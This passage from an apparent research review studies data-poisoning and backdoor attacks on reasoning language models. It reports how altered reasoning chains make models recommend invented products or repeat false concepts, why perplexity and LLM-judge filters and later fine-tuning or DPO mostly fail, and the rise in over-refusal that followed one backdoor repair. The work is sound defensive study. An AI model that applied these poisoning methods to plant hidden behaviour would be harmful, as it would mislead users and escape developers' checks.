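$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If one token in a hundred instead has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises to 2.18, so a few odd words barely raise the perplexity of a long chain. Fluent alterations may not raise it at all. In the *Thought-Transfer* tests, a perplexity threshold that removed 15% of the altered samples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than deleting samples at random.

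The second filter was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored each chain for consistency and checked for irrelevant digressions. At a threshold that discarded 2% of the clean samples, it caught 4% of the altered ones. At a threshold that discarded 14% of the clean samples, it caught 41% of the samples from a cruder version of the attack but only 18% of those from a subtler version.

In a dataset of 1,000 samples with 10 altered, the looser threshold would discard about 139 clean samples and two altered ones. The remaining eight altered samples would still make up almost 1% of the data.

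These figures are rough because the researchers compared 100 altered chemistry samples with 100 clean samples on other subjects. Some of the differences in score may reflect the subject rather than the tampering. Clean chemistry samples would have made a fairer comparison.

The filter in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* also raised many false alarms. It used DeepSeek-R1 to look for contradictions between the question, the reasoning and the answer. It flagged 63.8% of the poisoned samples in one set but also 43.9% of the harmless ones, because harmless reasoning often contains mistakes and detours. Each check took about 45 seconds. Checking a public dataset of 5.7 million samples one at a time would take more than eight years, though a developer could run many checks at once.

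Altered answers can be just as hard to filter out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) changed the answers instead of the reasoning. All 11 defences applied to the data failed, although audits of the trained model sometimes detected the attack.

### Further training on clean data

A developer can also train the poisoned model further and hope that the behaviour fades. The *Thought-Transfer* researchers tried more supervised fine-tuning on the 14B model and preference training with DPO on the 3B model:

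| Model and later training | Attack success | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, none | 81% | 86.0% |
| 14B, new clean data | 80% | 85.8% |
| 14B, new clean data plus the original data | 83% | 86.6% |
| 3B, none | 60% | 63.8% |
| 3B, DPO, one pass | 56% | 61.8% |
| 3B, DPO, two passes | 51% | 51.2% |

Fine-tuning made no real difference, although it had removed several of the backdoors that other researchers planted in Llama models. Two passes of DPO lowered the attack's success rate by nine points, but they also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 12 points. DPO seems to have weakened the attack by damaging the model's reasoning in general. With 100 test questions, part of the nine-point drop could also be due to chance.

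The DPO pairs were all about mathematics, so, as in *Sleeper Agents*, the loss had no term for the behaviour the developer wanted to remove. Pairs on the attacker's subject might work better, but the developer would have to know or guess that subject.

### When the poison stops short of the answer

*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* reports a more reassuring result. Its researchers, four of whom also worked on *Thought-Transfer*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 clean samples and a varying number of poisoned ones. The poisoned samples taught false links between mathematics problems, so that the model would start on one problem and end up solving another. Each contained only one link, which made the full chain harder to spot. The questions and final answers stayed correct.

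The table shows how often the finished model followed a false link in its reasoning and how often its answer was about the wrong problem:

| Poison in the training data | Reasoning poisoned | Answer poisoned | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 73.00% |
| 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67.00% |
| 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.50% | 66.00% |
| 17.4% | 63.75% | 14.00% | 68.00% |

Even at the highest level of poisoning, the wrong problem appeared in the answer less than a quarter as often as in the reasoning. On two sets of coding problems, 8 to 9% of answers were poisoned. As long as the training answers stayed correct, no variant of the attack exceeded 19.25%. The model completed chains of two links at most 6% of the time and chains of three at most 3%.

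The 14% figure may be slightly too low because it excludes responses that address the original problem but copy a wrong number from the poisoned reasoning. The researchers sometimes saw such responses, but the share of correct answers doesn't show how common they were. Two of the four problems often have the same answer, so a model that solves the wrong problem can still give the correct answer.

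The abstract partly attributes the low rate to models that "often recover" within their reasoning. However, the researchers found that the model openly debated the false links in only 17 of 680 chains (2.5%), and in one of these it still reached the wrong conclusion. Usually the model followed the false link to the end of its reasoning, then answered the original question as if the link had not appeared.

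The researchers' main explanation is that the model's reasoning and answer were disconnected. Special tokens mark where each begins, and the model seems to have associated the poisoned logic with the token that opens the reasoning. It then returned to its normal logic at the token that opens the answer. The poisoned samples may have taught it this, since each one paired false reasoning with a correct answer. In the factorization given at the start, the samples changed $p_\theta(r \mid x)$ but also trained $p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$ to give the correct $y$ after a false $r$.

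One variant supports this explanation. When the researchers also falsified the training answers for the last link, 84% of the test answers for that link were poisoned. The rate was still about 14% for the other two links, whose training answers stayed correct. Much of the apparent robustness therefore depends on the attacker not changing the answers.

This kind of robustness also creates a problem for guards that read the reasoning, such as TraceGuard, because a guard that flagged every false link would block many correct answers.

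### Why the two results differ

Both attacks left the training answers correct, but one changed up to 98% of the responses on its target subject and the other changed at most 19.25%. The amount of poison can't explain the gap, because the more successful attack used far less. Model size probably can't either, because the attack in *Thought-Transfer* grew stronger with model size up to 14 billion parameters, and nothing suggests that it would weaken sharply at 32 billion.

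The attackers' goals explain more of the difference. A question about study materials has many acceptable answers, so a model can recommend an invented textbook without contradicting anything it knows, but a mathematics problem has one right answer, which the model can often work out for itself. Success in *Thought-Transfer* also fell when the goal was to make the model repeat something false, to 43% and 22%, much closer to the 14%.

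The measures of success differ in the same direction. In *Thought-Transfer*, a response counts as a success if it contains the recommendation, regardless of the quality of the rest. In the experiment with divided poison, an answer counts only if it is about a different problem.

The training data probably matters as well. The divided poison came with correct answers to the problems under attack, which showed the model how to answer them despite the false reasoning. *Thought-Transfer* targets questions that are absent from the training set, so the set has no correct answers to them that could counteract the attack. Researchers could test this by adding a few clean samples on the target subject and checking whether the attack still succeeds.

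### What a training round would have to contain

The attackers in Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and GPT-Red all write text for the defender to read. They never produce an altered training set, so the defender gets no practice against one. Truong and Le start from poisoned models, but they teach the defender to point out odd words in the question, and Thought-Transfer adds none.

With poisoned data, the attacker chooses the dataset, and the parameters θ are the result. Write *M* for everything the developer does to turn a dataset into a finished model, including filtering, training and later repairs. The problem then becomes:

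$$\min_{M}\;\max_{\tilde{D}\in\mathcal{S}(D)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[L(M(\tilde{D}),\,x)\big]$$

In the formula:

- *D* is the clean dataset, and 𝒮(*D*) is the set of altered versions that the attacker may choose from, such as those that change the reasoning in at most 1% of the samples.
- *Q* is the distribution of questions on the attacker's subject.
- *L* is high when the finished model shows the attacker's behaviour.

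The defender can't solve this by improving a single model, because the next poisoned dataset would change its parameters again. What has to improve is *M*. A round could go as follows:

1. The attacker alters the reasoning in a small share of a clean dataset, aiming at a harmless test behaviour such as recommending an invented product.
2. The defender, who knows neither the behaviour nor the subject, filters the data, trains a model on it and makes any repairs.
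3. An evaluator asks the model questions on many subjects and compares its answers with those of a model trained on the clean data.
4. The attacker learns which alterations survived, and the defender adjusts the filter and the repairs to catch what they missed.

The comparison in step 3 is necessary because a single answer may look normal. Recommending a VPN is ordinary advice, and a judge that checks for harmful content, like the one in Self-RedTeam, would accept it. The problem shows up only over many answers. If the evaluator asked 1,000 questions spread evenly over 100 subjects, ten would concern the attacker's subject, and at the 69% rate about seven of those answers would recommend the same product. This makes the behaviour easier to find than behaviour triggered by a secret tag. A false claim in 22% of answers on that subject would appear only about twice and could easily pass for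 an ordinary mistake.

Such rounds would take a lot of compute. *Thought-Transfer* reports that fine-tuning the 14B model on 1,000 samples took about 3 hours and 20 minutes on four H100 graphics cards, so testing 100 versions of the poison would take about two weeks on the same hardware. Testing a new prompt requires generating only one response. Smaller models would need less compute, but the attack is weaker on them, so a defence that works at 1.5 billion parameters might fail at 14 billion.

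### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unreal Thinking*, tested a repair that could form the last part of *M*. They planted a backdoor that makes a model give harmful answers and matching reasoning when a fixed phrase appears in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the poisoned model on reasoning that assesses whether the request is safe, works through the task, and checks that the planned answer fits the safety assessment. The defender doesn't need to identify the trigger to use this method.

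The table shows the results before and after the repair. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with the trigger that drew a harmful answer. The other columns come from XSTest, which has unsafe prompts as well as harmless ones:

| Model | Attack success | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 99% → 0% | 15% → 34% | 8% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% → 1% | 16% → 30% | 3% → 10% |
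| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% → 0% | 14% → 22% | 4% → 10% |

The repair almost eliminated the triggered behaviour, but over-refusal rose on all three models and more than doubled on DeepSeek-7B. Qwen and Llama also answered more of the unsafe prompts in full, so on this test they became worse at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones, although Chang and colleagues describe the result as a stricter refusal policy. The share of school arithmetic problems that a model solved in at least one of five attempts fell by only one or two percentage points.

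The repair probably worked without the trigger because the trigger only makes the model answer harmful requests, and the training teaches the model to check whether requests are harmful. The models were also small, and in *Sleeper Agents* the smallest models lost their backdoors most easily. Chang and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, so it is unclear how much the three-part reasoning adds.

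They also tested only a backdoor with a fixed phrase in the prompt. The textbook and VPN recommendations in *Thought-Transfer* would pass a safety check because they aren't dangerous. The check would have to test whether the answer promotes something without good reason, or whether a claim is true.

Longer reasoning alone is unlikely to stop the attack. *Thought-Transfer* raised the limit on poisoned models' reasoning tokens, but the rate of unwanted recommendations stayed at about 80%. For a false concept, the attack's success fell by 12% as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the models reintroduced the concept at 4,096 tokens and above.
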